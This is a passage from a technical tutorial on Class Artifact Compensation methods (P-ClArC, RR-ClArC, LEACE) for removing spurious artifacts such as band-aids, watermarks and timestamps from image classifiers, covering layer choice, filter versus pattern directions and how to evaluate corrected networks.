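A direction from a single class may not work well on the others. For the shirt collars, Anders and colleagues took both sets of example images from photographs of men in the Adience dataset, because few women in it wear collars. Heatmaps showed that in photographs of men, the direction responded to collars and, more weakly, to uncovered ears, which probably often appeared with collars in the examples. In photographs of women, it responded less precisely to collars, and also responded to the shape of long hair in one image and a pearl necklace in another. In one photograph of a woman with a collar, the projection even increased the collar's relevance.

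Carelessly mixing classes in the example images adds class differences to the estimated artifact direction, but images from a single class may not show how the artifact appears in other classes. If a few examples from other classes are available, the user can leave them out of the estimate and use them to check whether the direction also works for those classes.

### Making pairs of images

Paired images avoid the matching problem, because each clean image serves as its own comparison. The user takes a clean image, adds the artifact, and computes the activations of both versions. The two sets then have the same classes, lesions and lighting. If the artifact is an object with fixed pixels $p$, such as a watermark, Anders and colleagues add it with

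$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ is the artifact's opacity at each pixel, from 0 outside it to 1 where it completely covers the image. They extracted several ImageNet watermarks by hand to do this. It is easier to add an opaque watermark than to remove one, because nobody knows what the pixels under it looked like.

Bareeva and colleagues rendered their pairs with FunnyBirds, and for ISIC2019 they superimposed reflections on clean images of benign keratoses. Band-aids can be added the same way, as Nauta and colleagues did with images of malignant lesions. Pairs can also be made without pasting in an object. Dreyer and colleagues brightened whole X-ray images of hands, and they hid a message in the least significant bits of skin images, a change barely visible to the human eye.

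Pairs generally give a direction closer to the changes that the artifact causes, but the pasted artifact can also cover other features. In FunnyBirds, the green box hides much of the beak in some images, so the difference between the activations reflects both the added box and the hidden beak. Bareeva and colleagues use large sets of pairs to reduce this effect. Averaging works if the box covers different things in different images, but if it usually covers the beak, the hidden beak remains part of the direction however many pairs there are.

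An added artifact can also be nearly invisible. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet photographs and found that a black timestamp on a dark background barely changed the activations. A pair like this contributes little except noise. A user can find such pairs by sorting all the pairs by the size of the activation change and checking the smallest.

A pasted artifact may also lack features of a real one, such as the shadow a band-aid casts and the way it pulls at the skin. It may have unnaturally sharp edges that the network represents differently. If real examples exist, the user should check that they also lie far out along a direction estimated from pairs.

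### The ImageNet experiment

Anders and colleagues studied how the choice of layer affects P-ClArC in a pretrained VGG16 on ImageNet. They had already found artifacts of varying complexity with SpRAy. Some appear in roughly the same pixels each time, such as a grey border around photographs of mountain bikes, or a laptop lid digitally rendered from one angle with different printed patterns. Others vary in position and appearance, such as the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. The researchers estimated each artifact's direction at layers 0, 4 and 10, where layer 0 is the input image itself, and applied P-ClArC at one layer at a time.

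For the measurements, they used validation images from 100 randomly chosen classes, always including the class with the artifact. They divided each image's class scores by the largest absolute score to make the images comparable, then averaged over images. On unaltered images, P-ClArC changed the average scores by at most 0.03, although individual predictions may have changed more.

They then simulated the artifact by adding the CAV to the activations of every image. For the mannequin head at layer 4, the averages were:

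| Setting | Score of the true class | Score of "stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| CAV added, no correction | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| CAV added, then P-ClArC | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The second row indicates that the direction represents something the network uses as evidence for "stole", but it doesn't show that this is the mannequin head. The recovery in the third row is only weak evidence that it is, because the projection cancels any shift along its own direction, whatever that direction represents.

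The experimenters cut the network off after the chosen layer, attached the linear classifier that defines the CAV, and ran LRP from its output. The resulting heatmap marks the pixels the classifier uses to recognise the artifact. They also compared heatmaps of ordinary predictions before and after P-ClArC to see which parts of the image had lost relevance.

For the laptop lid, the classifier at layer 4 used the full outline of the lid, and P-ClArC reduced its relevance. At layer 10, the classifier used only the corners, and P-ClArC also suppressed parts of the picture printed on the lid. The border around the mountain bikes gave similar results. The mannequin showed the opposite pattern. At layer 4, the classifier responded to both the head and the stole, while at layer 10 it responded almost only to the head. The bare upper bodies were also much clearer at layer 10, where P-ClArC even increased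 the relevance of the swimming trunks.

This fits what the layers of a convolutional network do. Early layers encode exact positions and simple patterns, which is enough to describe a fixed outline. Later layers respond to an object in roughly the same way wherever it appears, so different mannequin heads produce more similar activations.

But the evidence for this rule is limited. The heatmap comparison covers six artifacts and two layers, with three images for each artifact, and the experimenters judged the heatmaps by eye. The scores do not clearly support the rule either. Adding the CAV usually raised the artifact's class above the true class, but not for the laptop at layer 0 or the stole at layer 10, where the rule predicts good directions.

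The band-aids in ISIC2019 gave a similar result in another VGG16. At layer 4, the classifier for band-aids responded partly to the mole itself, and P-ClArC sometimes reduced the mole's relevance. At layer 10, the classifier responded to the band-aid, and the mole gained relevance after the correction. At layer 0, the direction was not meaningful, because adding the CAV lowered the average probability of "melanocytic nevus" from 0.51 to 0.00, when a band-aid should raise it.

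Rounded corners in the ImageNet class "stole" show how poor examples spoil a direction. SpRAy had found a cluster of photographs with this artifact, but they all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the two sets differed in the person and the garment as well as the corners. At layer 4, P-ClArC reduced the relevance of the corners, as intended. At layer 10, it mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, which the network should be using, and the corners became more relevant.

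No choice of layer really solves this, because the examples alone are not enough to tell which feature is the artifact. The early layer happened to favour the simpler feature. It would be better to round the corners of other photographs of stoles and pair each original with its edited copy.

### Flattening or pooling convolutional activations

A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each of its learned filters, or channels. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels with 14 by 14 positions each. The user can flatten these grids into one vector of 100,352 numbers, or pool them by taking the mean or maximum of each channel over all positions, which leaves 512 numbers.

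Dreyer and colleagues estimated directions from pooled activations. Delzer and Bender suspect this was meant to reduce noise, and add that pooling saves memory and computing time. They tuned the choice between mean, maximum and no pooling for each dataset.

A flattened direction has separate entries for each position, which suits an artifact that never moves. For one that moves, the direction spreads over all the places where the artifact occurs. Suppose a band-aid is equally likely to be in any of $K$ places and always causes the same shift $u$ in the channels at that place. The average shift is then $u/K$ at every place, and its cosine similarity to the shift in any single image is

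$$\frac{\lVert u \rVert^2 / K}{\lVert u \rVert \cdot \lVert u \rVert / \sqrt{K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

With only four places for the band-aid, the similarity is 0.5, so the projection would leave 87% of the length of each shift. Mean pooling avoids this problem because the pooled shift has the same direction wherever the band-aid is.

The projection itself is straightforward with a flattened direction: the formula applies to the whole vector, and the user then restores the grid. A pooled direction has one number per channel, so it does not fit the full activation, and the user must decide how to apply it at each position. Let $a_p$ be the channel values at position $p$ and $\bar{a}$ their mean over all positions. Two natural choices are

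$$a_p - vv^\top(a_p - z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_p - vv^\top(\bar{a} - z).$$

The local version on the left corrects each position by its own excess. The global version on the right computes one excess for the whole image and subtracts it at every position.

Suppose the reference value is 2, and an image has two positions with values 5 and 1 along $v$, with the band-aid at the first. The local version moves both to 2. In the global version, the mean is 3 and the excess is 1, so the positions become 4 and 0. The mean is 2 in both cases. ResNet18 averages over positions after its last block and then applies a linear layer, so both versions give the same prediction when applied right after that block. VGG16 has separate weights for each position, so its head can still detect the band-aid after the global correction. The local version removes this trace but also erases any useful variation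 between positions along $v$.

With maximum pooling, the reference value will often be higher than the typical value at a single position, because a channel's maximum is at least as large as its mean. If the reference value for clean images is 4, the local version would move the clean position in the example from 1 to 4 and make it look more like a band-aid. The user can still estimate $v$ from the maxima but should compute the reference value from the quantity that the projection changes.

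### Comparing layers

Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer for all their networks because it was the most likely to represent different concepts separately. This is a sensible default for a complex artifact, but the best layer for finding an artifact may not be the best for removing it. For example, the heatmaps of the laptop class separated best at the input, while P-ClArC worked best on the lid at layer 4.

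Counting corrected errors is a poor way to choose. In the shirt collar experiment, P-ClArC at layer 0 corrected 15.7% of the men and 7.6% of the women whom the network had misclassified, compared with 8.4% and 3.1% at layer 10. Yet the direction at layer 0 did not represent collars at all. Anders and colleagues suggest that a change in an early layer affects more of the network, so more predictions flip in both directions. A user can compare layers more carefully as follows:

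1. Choose an early, a middle and a late layer, and set aside some labelled images. Estimate $v$ and $z$ at each layer from the same remaining images, with the same kind of pooling.
2. Check whether the position along $v$ separates held-out images with and without the artifact, including images from other classes if there are any.
3. Compute heatmaps for the position along $v$. Reject a layer if they regularly highlight the lesion or another useful feature.
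4. If pairs are available, measure how closely $v$ matches the activation changes in pairs that did not contribute to it.
5. Compare the spread of clean images along $v$ with the shift that the artifact causes. Prefer a layer where the spread is small and the classes lie close together.
6. Apply P-ClArC at the remaining layers. Compare predictions on clean images and on images with the artifact added to the pixels, and keep a separate test set for the final result.

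The held-out images must include enough of the rare cases. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each of their smallest groups, so accuracy there could only be 0, 50 or 100%. They consider two images too few for choosing settings reliably. A user with so few may do better to rely on the heatmaps and additional pairs.

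## Choosing the artifact direction

Once the user has chosen the layer and the example images, there are two common ways to calculate the artifact direction $v$, and they can give very different directions.

### Filter and pattern directions

The filter direction is the original kind of CAV, the weight vector of a linear classifier. Most authors use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

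$$\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(w^\top a_i + b)\bigr),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of example image $i$ and $t_i$ is $+1$ if the image contains the artifact and $-1$ if it is clean. The sum penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours small weights. Logistic, ridge and lasso regression are alternatives that use other penalties. In each case, the user divides $w$ by its length to get $v$.

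The pattern direction reverses the prediction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, adapted it from neuroimaging research. They predict the activation of each neuron from the artifact label $q$, which is 1 for images with the artifact and 0 for clean ones. The slopes of these regressions form a vector $p$, which the user again scales to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}, \qquad v = \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert}.$$

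If a share $s$ of the examples contains the artifact, the variance of $q$ is $s(1-s)$, and the covariance is $s(1-s)$ times the difference between the mean activations with and without the artifact. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives $p$, which is therefore the mean activation with the artifact minus the mean activation without it. It has no settings to tune, whereas a filter depends on $\lambda$ and can also change with the random seed when there are few examples.

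### Why a good detector can be a poor direction to remove

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the artifact adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation. The lighting, which is unrelated to the artifact, also varies between images and moves the activation along $(1, 1)$. A clean image then has the activation $(e, e)$ and an image with the artifact has $(1 + e, e)$, where $e$ depends on the lighting and averages zero.

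The first neuron alone is an unreliable detector, because either the artifact or the lighting can raise its value. But the first value minus the second is 0 for clean images and 1 for images with the artifact. A classifier that separates the two sets well therefore has weights close to a multiple of $(1, -1)$, and the filter direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The second neuron gets a large weight because subtracting its value cancels the lighting, even though the artifact does not affect it.

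If we project along this filter direction, we subtract $(0.5, -0.5)$ from the artifact's shift and leave $(0.5, 0.5)$. The pattern direction is the difference between the two means, which is $(1, 0)$ as long as the lighting is the same on average in both sets. Projecting along it removes the whole shift. (It also gives the first neuron the same value for every image, so some information about the lighting is lost.)

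Repeating the filter projection does not solve the problem. After the first projection, a new classifier can still partly detect the artifact along $(1, 1)$, and removing that direction too reduces the activation to a constant. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from language processing, repeats projections in this way. Bareeva and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Kumar and colleagues, which found that INLP can remove features needed for the task along with the unwanted ones.

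Pahde and colleagues call all variation unrelated to the artifact label a distractor. They prove that a tilted weight vector can have a better expected objective than the true direction, both for logistic regression and for an SVM with enough perfectly separable examples. The size of the tilt depends on the rest of the noise. If the distractor along $(1, 1)$ has a variance of 1 and both neurons also have independent noise with a variance of $\sigma^2$, the weights with the least noise for a given response to the artifact are proportional to

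$$\left(1,\; -\frac{0.5}{\sigma^2 + 0.5}\right).$$

The cosine similarity between this filter and the artifact's shift is 0.77 with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and 0.95 with $\sigma^2 = 1$. It is higher in the second case because cancelling one distractor helps less when most of the noise is independent.

Differences in scale between neurons can also turn the filter away from the artifact's shift. Suppose the artifact adds $(1, 1)$ and both neurons are equally noisy, so the filter and the pattern are both proportional to $(1, 1)$. If the first neuron's output is multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weights for it are divided by 10, the network's predictions stay the same, but the artifact's shift and the pattern both become $(10, 1)$. Unpenalized logistic regression, however, makes the first neuron's weight ten times smaller, so the filter becomes $(0.1, 1)$ and its cosine similarity to the shift is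 only 0.20. Pahde and colleagues found that scaling the activations before training the classifier improves the filter, but point out that users often omit this step.

The pattern direction can also be inaccurate when few images contain the artifact, because unrelated variation only averages out over many images. Suppose the artifact's shift has a length of 5 in a layer with 512 neurons, each of which varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 images with the artifact and 490 without, the random error in the difference between the means has an expected squared length of $512\,(1/10 + 1/490) \approx 52$. The cosine similarity between the pattern and the true shift is then typically about $5/\sqrt{25 + 52} = 0.57$. With 100 images with the artifact, it rises to 0.90. Real neurons do not vary independently, so these numbers only illustrate how much the size of the smaller set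 matters.

### What remains after projecting along an imperfect direction

Let $u$ be the artifact's true shift, scaled to length 1, and let $c = v^\top u$ be its cosine similarity to the estimated direction. The projection leaves $u - cv$, whose squared length is

$$\lVert u - cv \rVert^2 = 1 - 2c^2 + c^2 = 1 - c^2.$$

So a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of the shift's length remains, which falls slowly at first as the direction improves. The cosine similarity $c$ must reach 0.87 to remove half the length and 0.995 to remove 90%.

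How much the remainder affects the prediction depends on the head. For a linear head with the weights $w$, the artifact's effect on the score is $w^\top u$ before the correction and $w^\top u - c\,w^\top v$ after it. In the lighting example, the filter projection leaves 71% of the shift's length whatever the head is, but the results for four heads are very different:

| Head weights | Artifact's effect on the score, uncorrected | After projecting along the filter | After projecting along the pattern | Sensitivity along the filter |
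|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.71 |

The second head happens to use the same weights as the filter, so the filter projection removes the artifact's entire effect. This may not be rare, since training a head on the same images can also produce weights that cancel distractors. The last head ignores the artifact until the filter projection makes it respond.

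The last column gives the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues introduced, calculated with the filter direction. It is zero for a head that relies on the artifact and negative for one that ignores it, so a user who tests for Clever Hans behaviour with a filter may reach the wrong conclusion. Pahde and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a FunnyBirds dataset with ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, while all other parts are random. A network can only classify these birds by using the defining parts. Sensitivities along pattern directions fully reflected this reliance in VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, but those along filter directions did so only in ResNet18.

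### Measured alignment

For real networks, researchers estimate the true shift by adding the artifact to an image and recording how the activation changes. The alignment of a direction is its mean cosine similarity to these changes. Bareeva and colleagues measured alignment for SVM filters and pattern directions in three networks. They calculated each direction once from pairs of images with and without an added artifact, and once from images already in the dataset.

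| Network | Artifact | Pattern, pairs | Pattern, dataset images | Filter, pairs | Filter, dataset images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Green box | 0.824 | 0.563 | 0.101 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18 | Reflection | 0.617 | 0.469 | 0.343 | 0.328 |
| ResNet18 | Band-aid | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| ResNet18 | Skin marker | 0.406 | 0.193 | 0.166 | 0.089 |
| VGG16 | Green box | 0.779 | 0.345 | 0.132 | 0.119 |
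| VGG16 | Reflection | 0.919 | 0.885 | 0.180 | 0.430 |
| VGG16 | Band-aid | 0.588 | 0.482 | 0.132 | 0.235 |
| VGG16 | Skin marker | 0.608 | 0.443 | 0.128 | 0.121 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Green box | 0.859 | 0.854 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.093 | 0.424 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 0.454 | −0.077 | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin marker | 0.440 | −0.012 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

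Inserting the first row's alignments as $c$ in $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ gives the fraction of the green box's shift, by length, that would remain after a projection. This is 57% for the pattern from pairs, 83% for the pattern from dataset images, and over 99% for the two filters. These percentages are upper limits on the average remainder, because each alignment is a mean over images and variation in the cosine between images lowers the average remainder.

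The pattern was better aligned than the filter in 21 of the 24 comparisons. All three exceptions are ISIC2019 artifacts in EfficientNet-B0, with directions computed from dataset images. For reflections, the filter's alignment was 0.424 and the pattern's was 0.332. For band-aids and skin markers, the pattern was almost perpendicular to the measured changes, and the filter was hardly better. For these two artifacts, projecting along either the pattern or the filter would remove about as little of the artifact as projecting along a random direction.

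Bareeva and colleagues do not explain the exceptions, but there are two plausible causes. First, for the directions from dataset images, they took the clean examples from ISIC2019 images without the artifact and do not mention restricting them to the artifact's class. If they included other classes, the pattern also contains part of the difference between the classes. Second, they measured the changes by pasting cut-outs of band-aids and markings onto clean images, and the network may represent these pasted artifacts differently from the real ones in the dataset.

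Pairs improved the pattern direction in all twelve rows but made the filter worse in four, including the row for reflections in VGG16, where the filter's alignment fell from 0.430 to 0.180. The filter may have worsened because a classifier needs only one reliable sign of the pasting, such as an unnatural edge, to tell the two versions of an image apart.

For pairs, the pattern is the average of the individual activation changes, so the projection removes that average and leaves the part that differs from image to image. The alignment of 0.406 for band-aids in ResNet18 suggests that different band-aids change the activation in different ways and that one direction cannot represent them all. The low value probably doesn't mean that a much better direction exists. Bareeva and colleagues do not mention setting aside separate pairs for the measurement, so the values for directions from pairs may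 be slightly too high.

### Correcting networks with each kind of direction

Pahde and colleagues compared pattern directions with SVM filters on three datasets with controlled concepts. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019. They also brightened 20% of the images in one of the five age groups in a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands. The third dataset was FunnyBirds, with one defining part per class. The pattern direction had a higher alignment than the SVM filter at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 on all three datasets. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as its training objective would suggest.

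They then used RR-ClArC, rather than P-ClArC, to correct networks for the timestamp, the brightness and the real band-aids in ISIC2019. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along $v$. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean images and on test images to which they added the artifact.

| Artifact | Network | Clean, original | Clean, pattern | With artifact, original | With artifact, SVM filter | With artifact, pattern |
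|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | VGG16 | 78 | 78 | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| Brightness | ResNet18 | 76 | 75 | 48 | 73 | 67 |
| Brightness | EfficientNet-B0 | 79 | 74 | 46 | 50 | 61 |
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 82 | 80 | 28 | 36 | 69 |
| Timestamp | ResNet18 | 84 | 76 | 54 | 59 | 73 |
| Timestamp | EfficientNet-B0 | 87 | 86 | 55 | 54 | 61 |
| Band-aid | VGG16 | 83 | 82 | 75 | 78 | 79 |
| Band-aid | ResNet18 | 84 | 83 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
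| Band-aid | EfficientNet-B0 | 87 | 84 | 82 | 82 | 79 |

The difference between the filter and the pattern is largest for the timestamp in VGG16, where correcting with the filter recovered eight points of accuracy and correcting with the pattern recovered 41. Artifact relevance, the share of the heatmap that falls on the timestamp, fell from 62% to 55% with the filter and to 26% with the pattern.

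The pattern was the better direction overall, but correcting with it sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images. In ResNet18, correcting for the timestamp with the pattern lowered this accuracy by eight points, compared with two for the SVM filter. ResNet18 also did better with the filter on the brightened X-rays, and Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artifact direction. The SVM filter can also lower accuracy substantially. In VGG16, it reduced accuracy on clean X-rays from 78% to 69%.

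The band-aid results give little reason to prefer either direction. Adding a band-aid lowered the scores of the original ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 by only about five points, so there was little to correct. The band-aids were also cut out using automatically estimated outlines, which Pahde and colleagues describe as error-prone.

These experiments are only indirect evidence for using pattern directions in P-ClArC. During fine-tuning, the other weights can adapt to a poor direction, but a projection removes the same component regardless of how useful it was. Pahde and colleagues also chose the penalty strength separately for each direction, so the table partly reflects those choices. Bareeva and colleagues applied projections, but only with pattern directions from pairs, so their results don't show how filters would have performed.

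Pahde and colleagues consider filters the better choice for deciding whether an image contains the artifact. A user of R-ClArC can therefore train a filter to detect the artifact and still project along the pattern direction.

### What a well-aligned direction removes besides the artifact

A direction can match the artifact's shift well and still overlap with features that the network needs. Bareeva and colleagues examined this entanglement in ResNet18 using the pattern direction for the green box, which had an alignment of 0.824. When they plotted 500 random clean images along this direction, the clean birds of class 1 lay far toward the green box end.

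The backdoor indicates class 1, so the network learned to give the same answer for green boxes and class 1 birds. A linear head can only do this if both move the activation in directions that raise the class 1 score. These directions therefore probably overlap somewhat in late layers, where the activation is already close to the answer. Suppressing the green box then pushes clean class 1 birds towards class 0, and some cross the decision boundary.

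Among the clean images in ISIC2019, those with pale skin or white patches lay furthest along the reflection direction. White patches may be relevant to the diagnosis, so setting all images to the same position along this direction could remove useful evidence.

Bareeva and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity between each artifact direction and the mean feature direction of each class. In EfficientNet-B0, trained on the FunnyBirds dataset with ten background objects, the values ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. The formula used for the artifact also gives the fraction of a class direction's length that remains after the projection. At a cosine similarity of 0.90, only 44% remains.

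That value is for one of the objects and class 2, even though the objects appeared only in training images of class 0. For five of the ten objects, the cosine similarity with class 0 was negative. We therefore cannot use where the artifact occurs in the data to predict which classes a projection will harm. Several objects also had very similar values to each other across all ten classes, which suggests that their directions are similar and therefore risky to project jointly.

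Entanglement limits what P-ClArC can achieve with any direction. Let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the artifact's true shift and a class direction $m$. Projecting along the true shift removes the artifact but leaves only $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$ of the class direction. To protect the class direction completely, $v$ must be perpendicular to $m$. The best such direction has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$ to the artifact's shift, so a fraction $s$ of the shift remains. With $s = 0.6$, the user can remove the whole artifact and keep 80% of the class direction, or keep the whole class direction but leave 60% of the artifact. That remainder points along $m$, so it still contributes to the head's evidence for the class.

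### Making correlated directions perpendicular

Some of the overlap between directions comes from the examples, and the user can reduce that part. For example, if timestamps often appear with white boxes, the difference between images with and without timestamps also includes part of the boxes' effect.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, calculate the directions for many concepts together and penalise overlap. If the rows of the matrix $C$ are the directions, scaled to length 1, they add the penalty

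$$\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

to the ordinary objective for pattern directions. The entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosine similarities between the directions, so the penalty is the sum of the squared similarities between different concepts, times $\alpha$. For two concepts with a similarity of 0.5, it is $0.5\,\alpha$, since each pair counts twice. The user can give extra weight to particular pairs.

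They tested this with P-ClArC on a VGG16 that classified blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. With the ordinary pattern direction, P-ClArC slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but clearly lowered it on clean images. With the perpendicular directions, the network did well on both. The heatmap for the ordinary timestamp direction also highlighted the box, while the heatmap for the perpendicular direction was largely confined to the timestamp.

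The ordinary direction was easy to improve on because Erogullari and colleagues define it by comparing images from both classes. If blond and other hair were equally common, 99% of the images with timestamps and 38% of those without would show blond hair. The direction would then contain 61% of the difference between the two classes, as well as 40% of the effect of a white box. Taking both sets from the blond images would remove the class difference, and using pairs would also remove the white-box effect. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty helps when the examples are confounded, but it does not show that the penalty improves on a direction computed from pairs.

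The penalty also requires labels for every concept that the user wants to protect, and few datasets have as many as CelebA. If the network represents two concepts by overlapping directions, making the estimates perpendicular moves at least one of them away from the true shift. Erogullari and colleagues watch for this by checking how well each direction separates images with and without its concept. On average, separation improved for small values of $\alpha$, changed little for moderate ones, and dropped sharply for large ones. The direction for pale skin improved most, and the one for young faces deteriorated most. This check can miss a direction that no longer matches the artifact's shift, because a direction that detects an artifact well can still be a poor one to remove.

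### LEACE and the covariance of the activations

P-ClArC uses $v$ both to measure an image's excess and to subtract it. A filter is better for measuring because it cancels unrelated variation, and the pattern is better for subtracting because it matches the artifact's shift. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, combines the two. For a single artifact, and with the clean mean $z$ as the reference point, its correction is

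$$h(a) = a - p\,\frac{w^\top (a - z)}{w^\top p}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} p,$$

where $p$ is the pattern before scaling and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the example activations. The vector $w$ is the filter that ordinary least-squares regression would give. (LEACE normally uses the mean of all examples in place of $z$, which shifts every corrected activation by the same amount.)

In the lighting example, $p = (1, 0)$ and $w$ is proportional to $(1, -1)$. An image with the artifact has an excess of 1, so LEACE moves it from $(1 + e, e)$ to $(e, e)$. Clean images have no excess, so LEACE leaves them unchanged. P-ClArC with the pattern direction moves both kinds of image to $(0, e)$ and so loses part of the lighting. Both corrections give the two sets the same mean, but among linear corrections of this kind that do so, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the examples. It can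 also avoid the trade-off between artifact and class if some combination of neurons responds to the artifact but not to the class.

This precision depends on a good estimate of $\Sigma$. The matrix has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 pooled values, and about five billion for the 100,352 flattened values in VGG16. With a few hundred examples, many directions show no variation, and small errors in the others can change $w$ a great deal. A new image may also vary in ways the examples did not. If a clean image has the activation $(0, 1)$, its measured excess is $-1$ and LEACE moves it to $(1, 1)$, while P-ClArC with the pattern direction leaves it unchanged. Bareeva and colleagues list LEACE as a candidate for reactive correction but do not include it in their experiments on skin lesions and birds.

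## Testing the corrected model

A projection may remove too little of the artifact or too much other information, and the user cannot rule out either fault from a single accuracy score. The user therefore compares the original and corrected networks on several sets of images, which should not include any that were used to compute the direction or the reference value.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. It can hide failures on small classes, so researchers also report macro F1. The F1 score of a single class is

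$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of images of the class that the network recognises, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of images from other classes that it wrongly assigns to the class. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a test set contains 800 benign lesions, 300 of them with a band-aid, and 200 malignant lesions, none of which has one. The original network correctly classifies 99% of the benign lesions with band-aids, 85% of the other benign lesions and 80% of the malignant ones. Pasting a band-aid into every image raises its accuracy on benign lesions to 99% and lowers its accuracy on malignant lesions to 30%. A perfectly corrected network would classify every image as if it had no band-aid. The table compares the original and perfectly corrected networks with one that always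 predicts "benign". It shows accuracy and macro F1 in percent, but only accuracy for the images with real band-aids, because these are all benign.

| Network | Ordinary test set | Clean images only | Images with real band-aids | Poisoned test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 / 82.8 | 83.6 / 80.8 | 99.0 | 85.2 / 68.1 |
| Perfectly corrected | 84.0 / 78.1 | 83.6 / 80.8 | 85.0 | 84.0 / 78.1 |
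| Always "benign" | 80.0 / 44.4 | 71.4 / 41.7 | 100.0 | 80.0 / 44.4 |

The correction lowers accuracy on the ordinary test set by 4.2 points. Every band-aid in this set appears beside a benign lesion, so relying on band-aids makes the original network more accurate. The corrected network must classify these lesions by their own appearance, and it misclassifies 42 more of them. It recognises far more malignant lesions with band-aids, but the ordinary test set contains none. Anders and colleagues expect a drop in accuracy after a successful correction, but note that it is hard to distinguish from a drop caused by simply confusing the network.

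The drop can also be too small to notice. In one of their experiments with tinted digits, the uncorrected networks scored only about 0.02 percentage points lower on a clean test set than on one with the usual 20% of one digit tinted. But when the experimenters tinted every test image, some of these networks fell to 10% accuracy, the score of a network that relies only on colour.

A perfect correction changes nothing on clean images, so a drop in score on them measures the damage to useful features. Comparing individual predictions is better still, because two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

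Scores on images that naturally contain the artifact are the hardest to interpret. The useless network in the last row of the table scores 100% on them, and the perfectly corrected network scores lowest. (With a backdoor, correction should instead raise accuracy on these images.) Macro F1 is also erratic when all the images belong to one class. For example, Bareeva and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.0% but a macro F1 of 32.8% for an uncorrected VGG16 on birds with artifact objects. The F1 score of the birds' true class is $2 \times 0.97 / 1.97 = 98.5\%$. If the errors fell into two other classes, each adds a zero to the average, which gives $98.5 / 3 = 32.8\%$.

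### Checking for collapse to a single class

A projection can do so much damage that the network gives the same answer for every image. Accuracy and macro F1 together can reveal this. If the predicted class makes up a share $p$ of a test set with $K$ classes, the accuracy is $p$. The network misses no image of this class and wrongly assigns it a share $1-p$ of the test set, while all other classes have an F1 score of zero:

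$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + (K-1)\cdot 0\right) = \frac{2p}{(1+p)K}.$$

After applying P-ClArC to an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ISIC2019, Bareeva and colleagues measured an accuracy of 51.5% and a macro F1 of 8.5% on clean images. With $p = 0.515$ and $K = 8$, the formula also gives 8.5%. About half of the images in ISIC2019 are melanocytic nevi, so the network probably classified every lesion as a nevus. Someone who saw only the accuracy could think the network still worked moderately well.

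A match is strong evidence of collapse but not proof, because other patterns of errors can occasionally produce the same two numbers. The formula is mainly useful for published results, since anyone who has the predictions can count how often each class occurs. It only applies if the average includes all $K$ classes.

### Poisoned test images

A poisoned test set has the artifact in images of every class, so the artifact no longer helps to predict the class. If the original network does much worse on these images than on the clean versions and the corrected network does not, the correction has worked for this form of the artifact.

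Accuracy can still mislead when the classes are unequal in size. In the band-aid example, the correction lowers accuracy on the poisoned test set from 85.2% to 84.0%, because most of the lesions are benign and the band-aid pushes the original network towards predicting "benign". Macro F1 rises from 68.1% to 78.1%, because the corrected network recognises 160 of the 200 malignant lesions instead of 60. A network that always predicts "benign" is unaffected by band-aids, so a user also has to check that the corrected network does well on clean images.

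The result also depends on how realistic the added artifact is. For their poisoned version of ISIC2019, Bareeva and colleagues cut reflections out of real images and added them to every test image. They used a heatmap $m$ to blend a clean image $x$ with an image $x_r$ that contains a reflection:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot x_r,$$

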